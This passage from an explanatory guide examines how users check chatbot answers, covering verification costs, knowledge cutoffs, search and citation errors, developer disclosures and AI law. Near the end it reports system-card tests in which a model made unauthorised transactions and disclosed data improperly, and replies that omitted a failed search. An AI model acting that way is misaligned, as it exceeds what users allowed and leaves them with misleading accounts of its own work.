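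People mention checking far less often when they describe real use. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 Reddit posts in which people described using a chatbot for their own legal problem. Only 17.3 percent mentioned an independent check, such as consulting an official source, a professional or a second model. People may check without mentioning it, and survey respondents may overstate how often they check, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two figures.

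How users check an answer matters as much as how often they check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 506 accounts by researchers, each describing one programming task done with AI. In 52.8 percent the researcher ran the code, and in 19.4 percent they read it. Only 2.8 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2.0 percent mentioned a review by another person. Of the 88 accounts of fixing a fault, 31 described no check except running the code, which shows that the error message has gone but not that the result is right. One researcher did a much better check with little effort by making two small data files with answers that were easy to work out and running the code on those first.

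The researchers' confidence in their checking had no reliable link to how they had checked. It rose with their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task (0.30). *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tested people in three waves and found them overconfident in their checking in every wave and on every type of problem. An organisation should therefore ask its staff what they did to check an answer, and ignore how sure they feel.

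In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use chatbots for their own research, without telling them that the study was about checking. Participants weighed the effort of a check against the value of the information, much as in the cost model. They checked selected points in chatbot summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. Checking takes less effort for someone who knows the paper, so this is a reasonable way to save effort, but it leaves the readers who know least about a paper with the least protection against errors. One participant checked one quotation, found it accurate, and accepted the next two without checking them.

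Bad experiences may make people check more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across invented cases several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 for checking by hand. But students who check more will also find more invented cases, so the survey can't show which came first.

### Tools that make checking cheaper

Products can make answers easier to check by showing where they came from or why they should be right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were false but plausible. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written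 by a language model.

The first two columns of numbers below come from the study. The last two are calculated from its accuracy and acceptance figures, given that 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 84% |
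| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the explanations accepted nearly everything, so they missed about 60 percent of the errors. They also trusted the AI more than the other groups did.

Suppose these rates held for a hospital that checks 1,000 extracted facts, 100 of them wrong. Staff who read explanations would finish in about seven hours, miss 60 errors and reject 17 correct facts. Staff who read paragraphs would need nine hours and miss 19 errors, but they would reject about 140 correct facts, which someone would have to recheck. The extra work is worth it for patient records.

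The study probably exaggerates the danger of explanations, because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, including the false ones. The participants also had little reason to care about the articles. For answers that drew on several parts of the text, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. People with paragraphs fell in between, so short extracts may not be enough for checking such answers.

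Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output for 280 sentences it was unsure about. Without help, people were right 69.3 percent of the time. Search results with quoted passages raised this to 73.3 percent, and no other form of help made a significant difference. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. In a later round, when participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate.

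Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Users can apply this to any assistant by asking for the passage that supports an answer and reading it before any explanation. They should open the source itself, because a cited page may not support the answer.

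When a whole answer would take too much work to check, users may still be able to check part of it. mySociety wanted lists of the members of parliamentary groups from dozens of websites and expected a language model to invent names, so it wrote a program to confirm that each name the model extracted appeared on the website. The program catches invented names but not members the model missed.

It can also help to ask the same model, in a second request, to check the facts in a problem. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave a model tax problems with contradictory facts. When asked to solve a problem, the model ignored the contradiction and gave a confident answer, but when asked to check the same facts, it reported the conflict. Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail on the same prompt, so asking a different model whether an answer is right is less reassuring than it sounds. Fifteen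 of the Reddit posts described comparing several models in this way.

Organisations can also avoid repeating the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a scientific paper has to do the work again. If a hospital pharmacist checks an AI-written dosing sheet once and marks the source of each figure, each of 200 nurses can confirm a figure in seconds.

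### Users who cannot check

The most serious objection follows from Fok and Weld's fifth step. People often turn to a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to do a task, and without that knowledge they can't check the result either. Owens and colleagues argue that AI legal advice shifts the work of checking onto the people least able to do it, who then judge the advice by whether it reads like a lawyer's letter. They cite a 2022 estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

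For someone who can't do the task alone, *w* has no meaningful value. Their alternative to an unchecked answer may be no answer, and the rule "use only what you can check" would help them least. A better rule would separate the parts of an answer they can check from the parts they can't. A tenant can look up a filing deadline on the court's website, but could ask an advice service about a legal strategy they can't judge themselves. In 30 of the 153 Reddit threads, users brought the chatbot's advice to the forum while they could still change their plans. That gives them an outside check, though they don't know how competent the people who reply are.

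### Why checking lapses

As models improve, a user who checks will find fewer errors and may stop. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said that they had done exactly this. The cost model shows when that is reasonable. Compared with accepting every answer unread, checking pays only if

*c* < *p*(1 − *m*)(*L* − *w*)

For the 60-minute task with the 5-minute check that misses 30 percent of errors, checking saves time on average at a 10 percent error rate if an error would cause more than about two hours of extra work. At a 1 percent error rate, the threshold is about 13 hours. Users are therefore right to stop checking some answers, but there is a risk that they will also, out of habit, stop checking answers where an error would do a lot of damage.

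*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that checking has survived in medicine and law because skipping it has such serious consequences there. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is less optimistic, predicting that the cost of producing work will fall faster than the cost of verifying it, because experts are scarce and the results of long tasks take time to appear.

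An organisation can decide in advance which tasks always get checked, whatever the model's record, and check a random sample of the rest. If 5 percent of a ward's routine answers are wrong, carefully checking 50 of them at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one error.

### Errors that leave nothing to check

Omissions and wrong framing are harder to check for, because every statement in the answer can be true. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe an "illusion of relevance", in which a reply appears to answer the prompt because it repeats the prompt's words. One participant wanted papers about storytelling in design for people with health conditions. The first reply mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph, but the papers it listed were not about it. The participant discovered this only after a later reply seemed off and they laboriously reread the conversation.

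A user who checks only what looks suspicious will miss errors like these, and reading the answer more carefully won't help much. Users do better if they write down, before asking, what a good answer must contain. A doctor who wants a summary of a patient's history could list allergies, current medicines and recent operations, then look for each in the record. This catches an omission only if the doctor thought to list the item. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the doctor has to read the whole record, and then *c* is about as large as *w* and the summary has saved almost nothing.

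### How well each kind of lesson survives an update

A failure map, meaning a list of failure regions, depends on *p*, which can change with every release, while *c* and *w* depend mostly on the task, the user and the reference material at hand. If a check takes 5 minutes and the task takes 60, the advice stays the same when the error rate falls from 40 to 4 percent. If the check takes 50 minutes, a fall from 25 to 10 percent reverses the advice. Advice based on quick checks should outlast most updates, but advice about answers that take a long time to check needs a current failure map.

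Most of the warnings about GPT-3.5-turbo's mathematics no longer applied to GPT-4o, but a student who had learned to check a solution by substituting it back into the equation could have done so with both models. However, *Who Checks the Citations?* found no consistent fall in false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT, so a warning about those would have stayed accurate.

Advice about checking can also go out of date, and users may find that harder to notice. Suppose an old model invents 10 of every 100 legal citations and misdescribes another five. Checking that each case exists catches 10 of the 15 errors. If the next model invents only one case but still misdescribes five, the same check catches one of the six errors. The user sees 99 real cases out of 100 and feels safer, although five errors still get through. An update can also make checking slower, such as when the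 product stops showing quoted passages or starts returning a whole report instead of a paragraph.

A maintainer can test for this after an update by mixing known errors, including omissions, into a practice set and counting how many of them staff catch with their usual check. None of the studies above compared teaching people which answers they can check with teaching them a failure map, so the advantage of the first lesson is still a prediction from the cost model. Until someone runs that trial, a hospital can use both, with a permanent rule to compare every dose with the drug reference and a dated list of weak spots for answers that staff can't check quickly.

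## Tell users how current an answer is and where it came from

A drug reference shows when its publisher last revised it, but an assistant's answer often has no such date. The model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. An answer produced without a web search can't include last week's drug recall or court ruling.

Events after a model's training cutoff look like the easiest failure region to explain, because most developers publish the cutoff date and anyone can tell whether an event came before or after it. Failures on a type of task are harder to explain, because a nurse, for example, may not recognise "how many ml for 250 micrograms?" as a dose conversion.

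Accuracy can also drop very sharply. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about 1,700 questions on news events since 2021, roughly seven for each week. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024, which nobody could have answered in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.57 on events from November 2024 and 0.14 on events from January 2025.

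A model's published cutoff date is less useful than it seems, because the model's knowledge often ends at a different date and many questions depend on recent events without mentioning them.

### Where a model's knowledge really ends

The table compares the stated cutoffs of four models with monthly scores from the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. Each score comes from about 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

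| Model | Stated cutoff | Events six months earlier | Events three months earlier | Events in the stated month | Events one month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 1.71 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had little information about the last month before their cutoffs, probably because people keep writing about events for years and most of that text didn't exist when the companies collected their data. Claude Opus 4.5 had little information about the half year before its cutoff. Grok 4 had some information about the month after its cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a 2025 paper on testing models with past events, also warns that a model's knowledge can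 extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

Caution may explain part of the drop. The models were instructed to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, and a model that declines to answer scores zero even if it has some relevant knowledge. All four models are also about a year old. Still, a maintainer who moved the stated date back by six months would have been safe with three of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 would have needed about eight months.

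A single date also hides differences between subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular source is current. They measured how well a model predicted versions of the same documents from successive months, and took the date of the best-predicted version as the effective cutoff. Effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the reported cutoff, and from one source to another within the same model. Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to leftover duplicates in the training data and old content in newly collected web pages.

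A model's knowledge can end at very different dates for different subjects. Meta gives Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff as December 2023, but the model's scores on news events fell in February 2023 and again in September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with multiple-choice questions on American inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the middle of 2021, ten quarters before the stated cutoff. On the same questions, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching OpenAI's stated cutoff. The estimates depend on how the researchers distinguish knowing from guessing, but a user who asks Llama about both elections and mortgage rates would need at least two dates.

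A model's facts can come from different years, even within one subject. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models on 18 facts that change over time, using three wordings for each. Some answers were current and others were years out of date.

### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

Users will naturally ask a model for its cutoff, but its answer can be off by years. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states and two years before the point where the model's scores dropped.

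A wrong reply about a model's cutoff can also feed a folk theory. In May 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked GPT-5.5 for its cutoff and was told June 2024. In a post titled *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), the user took this as a sign that OpenAI was secretly sending requests to an older model. GPT-5.5's published cutoff is 1 December 2025, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a compilation of developers' documentation. The compilation also offers a more ordinary explanation, which it attributes to the makers of the Qwen models, that developers don't train models to identify themselves.

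Asking about a single fact works somewhat better. Qian and colleagues had models pick an answer and state whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5 got 76 percent of the harder facts right but claimed to know only 38 percent of the full set. It understated its knowledge of old facts, but it said it was guessing on nearly all 231 facts from after its knowledge cutoff, which is what a user most needs. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know 22 percent of the facts from after its cutoff, though it was only guessing.

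Testing the model with a recent event can also mislead users, because developers sometimes add newer facts to the system prompt. One notice for Claude Opus 5, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, described a dispute over export controls that happened after the model's training data ended. A user who asked about that dispute would have got a correct answer and might have assumed that the model knew other news from that month.

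### Questions that don't look recent

It is harder for users to notice that the answer depends on the date when they ask about lead in a worker's blood than when they ask who won yesterday's election. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a level of 15 µg/dL in manufacturing workers required action. That value became the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model answered from older, laxer American standards and gave no sign that they might be out of date. The answer would have been a poor guide for a European employer, and the question contained no hint that there might be a newer rule.

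The risk therefore depends on how fast the facts change as well as on the age of the model's knowledge. If a rule changes at random moments, on average once every *T* years, the chance that it has changed at least once in the last *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*)

If a model's knowledge is six months old, the chance that a rule has since changed is about 5 percent for rules that change once a decade on average and 39 percent for rules that change once a year. If its knowledge is two years old, the chances are 18 and 86 percent. Guidance should therefore name the fast-changing subjects that its readers ask about, such as prices, benefit rates, software versions and treatment guidelines. Readers would not think of blood lead limits if the warning said only that the model "may not know recent events".

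A newly released model may not have recent knowledge. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* reports that Google's documentation listed January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out about 16 months later, in May 2026.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for software developers, distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1 both are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives only the end of the training data, July 2025. That date overstates the model's knowledge by five months, and ordinary users are the least likely to know that coverage of those months is thin.

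OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also a page for software developers, gives a single date, 30 April 2026. Anthropic's overview of its current models gives one date, June 2026, for every model and refers readers elsewhere for the two separate cutoffs.

A date on a web page doesn't help much if the user can't tell which model wrote an answer. According to the system prompt Anthropic publishes for its chat app, people can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages may come from a model with a different cutoff. Users can also turn web search on or off, according to another of Anthropic's published prompts. Two colleagues who ask the same model the same question can therefore get one answer from memory and one from today's web.

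Outsiders can't read all the rules for these answers. When Willison asked Claude why part of its instructions was missing from the published prompt, it replied that other blocks, including guidelines for web search and citation, are added separately. This explanation comes from the model itself and may be wrong.

### What happens when an assistant searches

Search is the usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge. The assistant retrieves documents when the user asks a question and bases its answer on them, which is called grounding. This takes five steps, and an error at any of them can leave the user with an outdated or unsupported answer.

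| Step | What can go wrong | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The assistant treats a changing fact as settled, or the user has search switched off | An answer without links |
| Retrieve pages | The search misses the newest page, or the publisher blocks the assistant | Links to other pages, with no sign of the missing one |
| Select passages | The assistant picks an old article, or one about another country | A working link, whose date may appear only on the page itself |
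| Write the answer | The assistant misreads a passage or fills a gap from memory | Fluent text in which old and new facts look alike |
| Cite | The link is broken or invented, or leads to a page that doesn't support the sentence | A link that looks normal until someone opens it and reads the page |

Users can spot only the first error from the answer itself, and only if they know that missing links suggest an answer from memory. They can find broken links by clicking them. To catch the other errors, they have to read the source and sometimes look for a newer one.

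*Plausibility as Failure*, the study of chatbot answers by researchers in Portugal, recorded several of these errors in 2025 with web browsing switched on. The researchers asked how a change made to the national health service in March of that year affected patients. ChatGPT supported part of its answer with a 2021 article that dealt only with the service's managers, and DeepSeek mixed up the health systems of Portugal, Spain and Australia. When asked about laws restricting AI in public schools, ChatGPT linked to Reddit posts and to pages that didn't exist.

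Gemini's mistake was harder to spot. When asked about an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, it described the summit's outcomes and cited real, credible sources that discussed the supposed topics but not the summit itself. A user who only checked that the links worked would have found nothing wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* used 23 questions, some of them designed to mislead, so it shows which errors occur but not how often.

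### Two audits of answers with sources

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked the tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that, when pasted into an ordinary Google search, returned the original article in the first three results.

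Together, the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Some tools linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original. Paid versions of two tools gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often.

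Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary questions. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, although a tool that can't reach a page could still report that. The researchers ran each query only once. They asked for the publication date but didn't grade it, so the audit doesn't measure how well the tools date their sources.

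*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used more natural questions. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. At least one significant problem appeared in 45 percent of answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31 percent, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasters' association AIB. Major accuracy problems, which include outdated information, affected 20 percent.

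Sourcing was a more common problem than accuracy. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing (EBU 2025, press release). If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The published totals don't separate outdated facts from invented ones, so we can't tell from them how much search reduced errors from outdated knowledge.

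In its full report, the BBC/EBU team describes improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the results from all the broadcasters aren't directly comparable with that study's. Both audits tested products from 2025, and newer assistants may do much better. The same kinds of error will probably persist even as the error rates change. A companion toolkit from BBC/EBU lists these errors, including invented links, wrong attribution of republished articles, and false claims about whether a source is available. A maintainer could use that list to grade a current assistant.

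### A law that changed last month

Suppose that on 5 December a tenant asks, "How much notice does my landlord have to give me?" On 1 November, the law raised the required notice from two months to four. The assistant's training data ends in June.

If the assistant answers from memory, it replies "two months" without links. Users can't tell from the wording that the rule has changed, because the model learned the old rule from thousands of pages that were right when published.

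If the model searches and finds the new rule, it replies "four months, since 1 November" and links to a government page updated in November. If it instead finds a popular advice page from 2024, it replies "two months" with a working link to that page, which does give that figure. This answer is as wrong as the one from memory, but the link makes it look better supported.

A link therefore means that the assistant probably searched, but not that the answer is current. The date of the source is more useful. A page from 2024 can show what the law was in 2024, and the tenant, who doesn't know that anything has changed, should treat its age as a reason to look further. A recent date doesn't prove that the answer is current, because a site may update the date without revising the text, or an article may describe a law that hasn't taken effect. The best evidence is an official page that states when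 the current rule came into force.

Tenants can ask for that cue: "Search the government's website. When did the current rule take effect, and has it changed since June?" They can then open the page and check the date in a minute or two. If the assistant doesn't search, the most helpful reply would be "Two months as of June 2026. I haven't checked for later changes." An organisation that runs its own assistant could require this wording for the fast-changing subjects on its list.

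Asking a model to answer as of a past date doesn't help a user find out, for instance, what the law was when a lease began. Qian and colleagues told models to assume it was the end of the month before each fact. GPT-5's claims that it already knew the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy stayed at about 75 percent. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but didn't remove its later knowledge. Someone who needs an old version of a law is better off finding a dated copy.

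### Do users notice?

The evidence on whether people notice such cues is indirect. The three evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* were academics who knew they were judging the answers, but as the tasks grew denser, they still relied more on surface features and let well-presented but wrong answers pass. An earlier BBC report, which the Tow Center quotes, found that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even when the answer is wrong. A familiar name next to a link may therefore draw attention away from the date.

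A hospital could test this by rewriting the tenant's three answers for a treatment guideline that changed last month. Each staff member would see one version and say whether they would act on it or look further. Half of those who get the outdated source would see its date next to the link, and the other half would have to open the page to find it. If the visible date cut the share who would act on the answer from 70 to 50 percent, a test with about 93 people in each half would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Some staff should also see a correct answer with an old source, for a guideline that hasn't changed in years. If they reject that too, seeing the date has made them distrust anything old, and the display should also show when someone last confirmed that the guideline was still in force.

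## Write capability guidance as a developer

A hospital has to find an assistant's weaknesses from the outside, using a few hundred graded answers. The developer has far more test results, knows in advance when the model will change, and can show a message to every user. Yet in late 2026 the main developers tell ordinary users little about which questions their models are likely to get wrong, though they give programmers and researchers more specific information.

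### What ordinary users see

Most users see only a one-line warning near the chat box. Gemini's is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes ChatGPT's as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Both warnings would apply equally well to GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Microsoft's design advice page *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's warning as an example of that practice, although users can't learn from it how often Gemini fails or at which tasks.

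OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns of wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and studies, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. It also says that ChatGPT can't reliably judge whether an AI wrote a text. Teachers can use this failure pattern because they can recognise the question before asking it.

Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* mentions confusion about current events and convincing but baseless quotations, and advises users to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns of errors about people and about how Gemini itself works, and tells users not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* gives the most informative general statement, that made-up answers are more likely when a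 question is ambiguous, the details are very complex or specific, or the answer depends on recent information.

The table below compares these statements on the same four questions. Suppose the assistant often fails on the first three and almost never on the fourth. The table shows whether a user who took each statement literally would treat each question as risky.

| Statement | "How many ml for 250 micrograms?" | "Did this guideline change last month?" | "Did ChatGPT write this essay?" | "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" |
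|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's standing notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic on high-stakes advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google on professional advice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI on ambiguous, specific or recent matters | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI on who wrote a text | No | No | Yes | No |

The advice about high-stakes or professional questions helps users judge how serious an error would be, which they need to know when deciding whether to check. But it doesn't help them judge how likely an error is, and in a hospital it applies to nearly every question. Only the last two statements identify some questions as riskier than others. None of the five clearly separates the dose conversion from the paracetamol question.

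Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot* (2026), dated 10 November, gives an example that users can try themselves. If Copilot translates "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and back into English, "she" may become "he". Microsoft also states that Copilot performed best in English "at the time of releasing Copilot", and that newer models have improved performance in other languages. A Turkish speaker can't tell from this how large the gap is now. Microsoft broadly defines Copilot's performance as the application performing "as users expect", rather than as accuracy, because users differ in what they find useful. This standard is awkward because users often expect the wrong things.

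### Who reads which document

Anthropic's help page has a title that a user would search for after noticing a bad answer. So does another page listed under *Troubleshooting*, about Claude producing dead links and falsely claiming to have sent emails. Pages like these mostly reach people who have already caught an error, but the least skilled users Potts and Sudhof studied rarely showed any sign of catching one.

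Courses reach people who want to improve how they use models. Anthropic's five-minute video *Can you trust what AI tells you?* describes trust as a matter of degree and names invention and agreeing too readily with the user as two ways answers go wrong. OpenAI's course page *Responsible and safe use* recommends turning on search when recency matters and opening the links. Both teach checking habits that remain useful after a model update, but neither lists tasks that models do poorly.

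For *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, Anthropic had Claude interview 129 people who had signed up for its courses. About half described checking answers against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. Among the 62 who named an obstacle to judging answers, the most common was not knowing enough about the subject, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. Two-thirds of those who said how often they used AI used it every day, so beginners may have other problems. The study's advice includes asking Claude to quote its source for each claim and label any claim without one "unsourced", and lining up experts to ask. A list of Claude's known weak spots would also have helped people who can't judge an answer themselves, because it would have shown them when to ask an expert.

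Programmers get guidance of that kind. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers a single model and tells readers to start with the section that matches the behaviour they observe, such as ending a turn before the work is done or repeating existing code instead of merging it. Someone using the same model in the chat app would have to know the page exists and read past the parts about system prompts.

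### From the system card to the user

The most detailed documents are system cards, which developers publish with a new model to report on its tests and risks. They are read mainly by researchers, regulators and specialist commentators. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the card for a broader audience, but still assumes some familiarity with system cards and suggests that confused readers ask a chatbot.

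In that card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, can stay almost the same while a model's answers become less reliable. Suppose the old model answers 60 of 100 such questions, 50 of them correctly, and declines the other 40. The new one answers 79, 59 of them correctly. Their net scores are 40 and 39, but the chance that any given answer is wrong has risen from 17 to 25 percent. A user who had learned to trust the old model's definite answers should trust the new model's less.

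Anthropic's help page on misleading responses covers Claude in general, without naming models, and has nothing on how often Claude admits that it doesn't know. The launch post for the next version, Fable 5.2, opens with how Anthropic's models have improved in coding, reasoning and vision. Yet the finding would fit in two sentences: "This version is less likely than the last one to tell you that it doesn't know a fact. If an answer has no links, look up any name, date or figure you plan to use."

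Even a careful reader of a system card may find little about wrong answers. OpenAI begins its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by listing the seven most important things to know about the model's safety. They concern matters such as hacking, misuse and the model's behaviour as an agent, but not factual errors. Later, OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test on ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a factual error, but the text doesn't name any subject on which errors remain.

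The card is much more specific about actions. It reports tests of Astra in simulated workplaces designed to elicit mistakes, with default user safeguards on. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests, disclosed data improperly in 4.5 percent, and took no destructive actions. Everyday rates are probably much lower, but a user could still conclude that purchases and outgoing data need closer checking than file deletions. OpenAI could sort factual errors by subject in the same way.

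Another test in the card measures whether a model's replies disclose that its search tool isn't working. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies left this out ten times as often as Astra's. OpenAI advises users on its help page to look for web sources in the reply to see whether ChatGPT searched. That is the right precaution, but users would have more reason to take it if OpenAI also explained there that a reply may not mention a failed search.

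### A classroom test of general reminders

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested general notices on 199 computer science students at a Canadian university in March and April 2024. The students had a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment on databases. Before using it, one group read the tutor's full system prompt, another read a short summary of its goals and restrictions, and a third read an unrelated text. Separately, for about half of the students, the researchers told the tutor to end every reply with a reminder, such as advice to verify the information.

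Students first answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor was often wrong. Scores fell by an average of 0.10 on a question worth one mark, while students' confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw reminders lost an average of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06). If the two groups were about the same size, the true benefit of the reminders could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 0.18.

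Bo and colleagues recommend reminders as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance. Their result is a better reason to test reminders than to adopt them as a general rule, because it comes from one question on which the tutor mostly misled students. Anything that made students ignore the tutor would have raised their scores on that question, even if it also made them ignore good advice on others. Students who saw reminders also wrote longer messages (26 words on average, compared with 22), perhaps because they explained themselves more. The researchers warn that the effect of reminders may wear off.

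The texts about the tutor's purpose did not improve scores. They made students expect more help, and ratings of the tutor's helpfulness then fell further than in the group that read the unrelated text. However, unjustified confidence grew less among students who read the full system prompt. When asked what else they would have liked to know, students mentioned accuracy statistics, the course topics the tutor had information about, and mistakes other people had found.

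Newer evidence is less direct. Blanchard and colleagues' 2026 review found that general warnings had the weakest effects of the approaches it covered. Anthropic has tried an add-on that makes Claude pause after complex tasks to suggest further checks. The company calls the results from a few companies "directional evidence" that such pauses help, but gives no figures.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates what companies tell each other more than what they tell the public. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it documentation that allows "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum contents include the intended tasks, the input formats and the licence, but not error rates. The main duty to people chatting with an assistant is in Article 50, which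 has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose more. Their instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which comes close to a list of where the system fails. The instructions are for "deployers", which include hospitals but not people using the system privately. Under the 2024 text, Article 13 was to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so a hospital should confirm the date for the product it uses before relying on Article 13.

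A general-purpose assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, because the classification depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. Telling users not to rely on the assistant for medical advice may therefore help keep it out of the high-risk category as well as warn them. If a hospital then adopts it for a high-risk purpose, Article 25 can make the hospital the provider, responsible for writing the instructions.

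California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, listing the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. A company can meet all these requirements without naming any kind of everyday question that its model gets wrong.

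### Why developers stay general

Some of the reasons are public, and others have to be inferred from what companies do. In September 2023, a Google product director told the journalist Casey Newton that the company's chatbot, then called Bard, didn't check all its answers automatically because people used it in so many ways that checking was often unnecessary, for instance for a poem. Raicu replied in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post*, a 2024 essay from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, that checking is still just as important for other requests.

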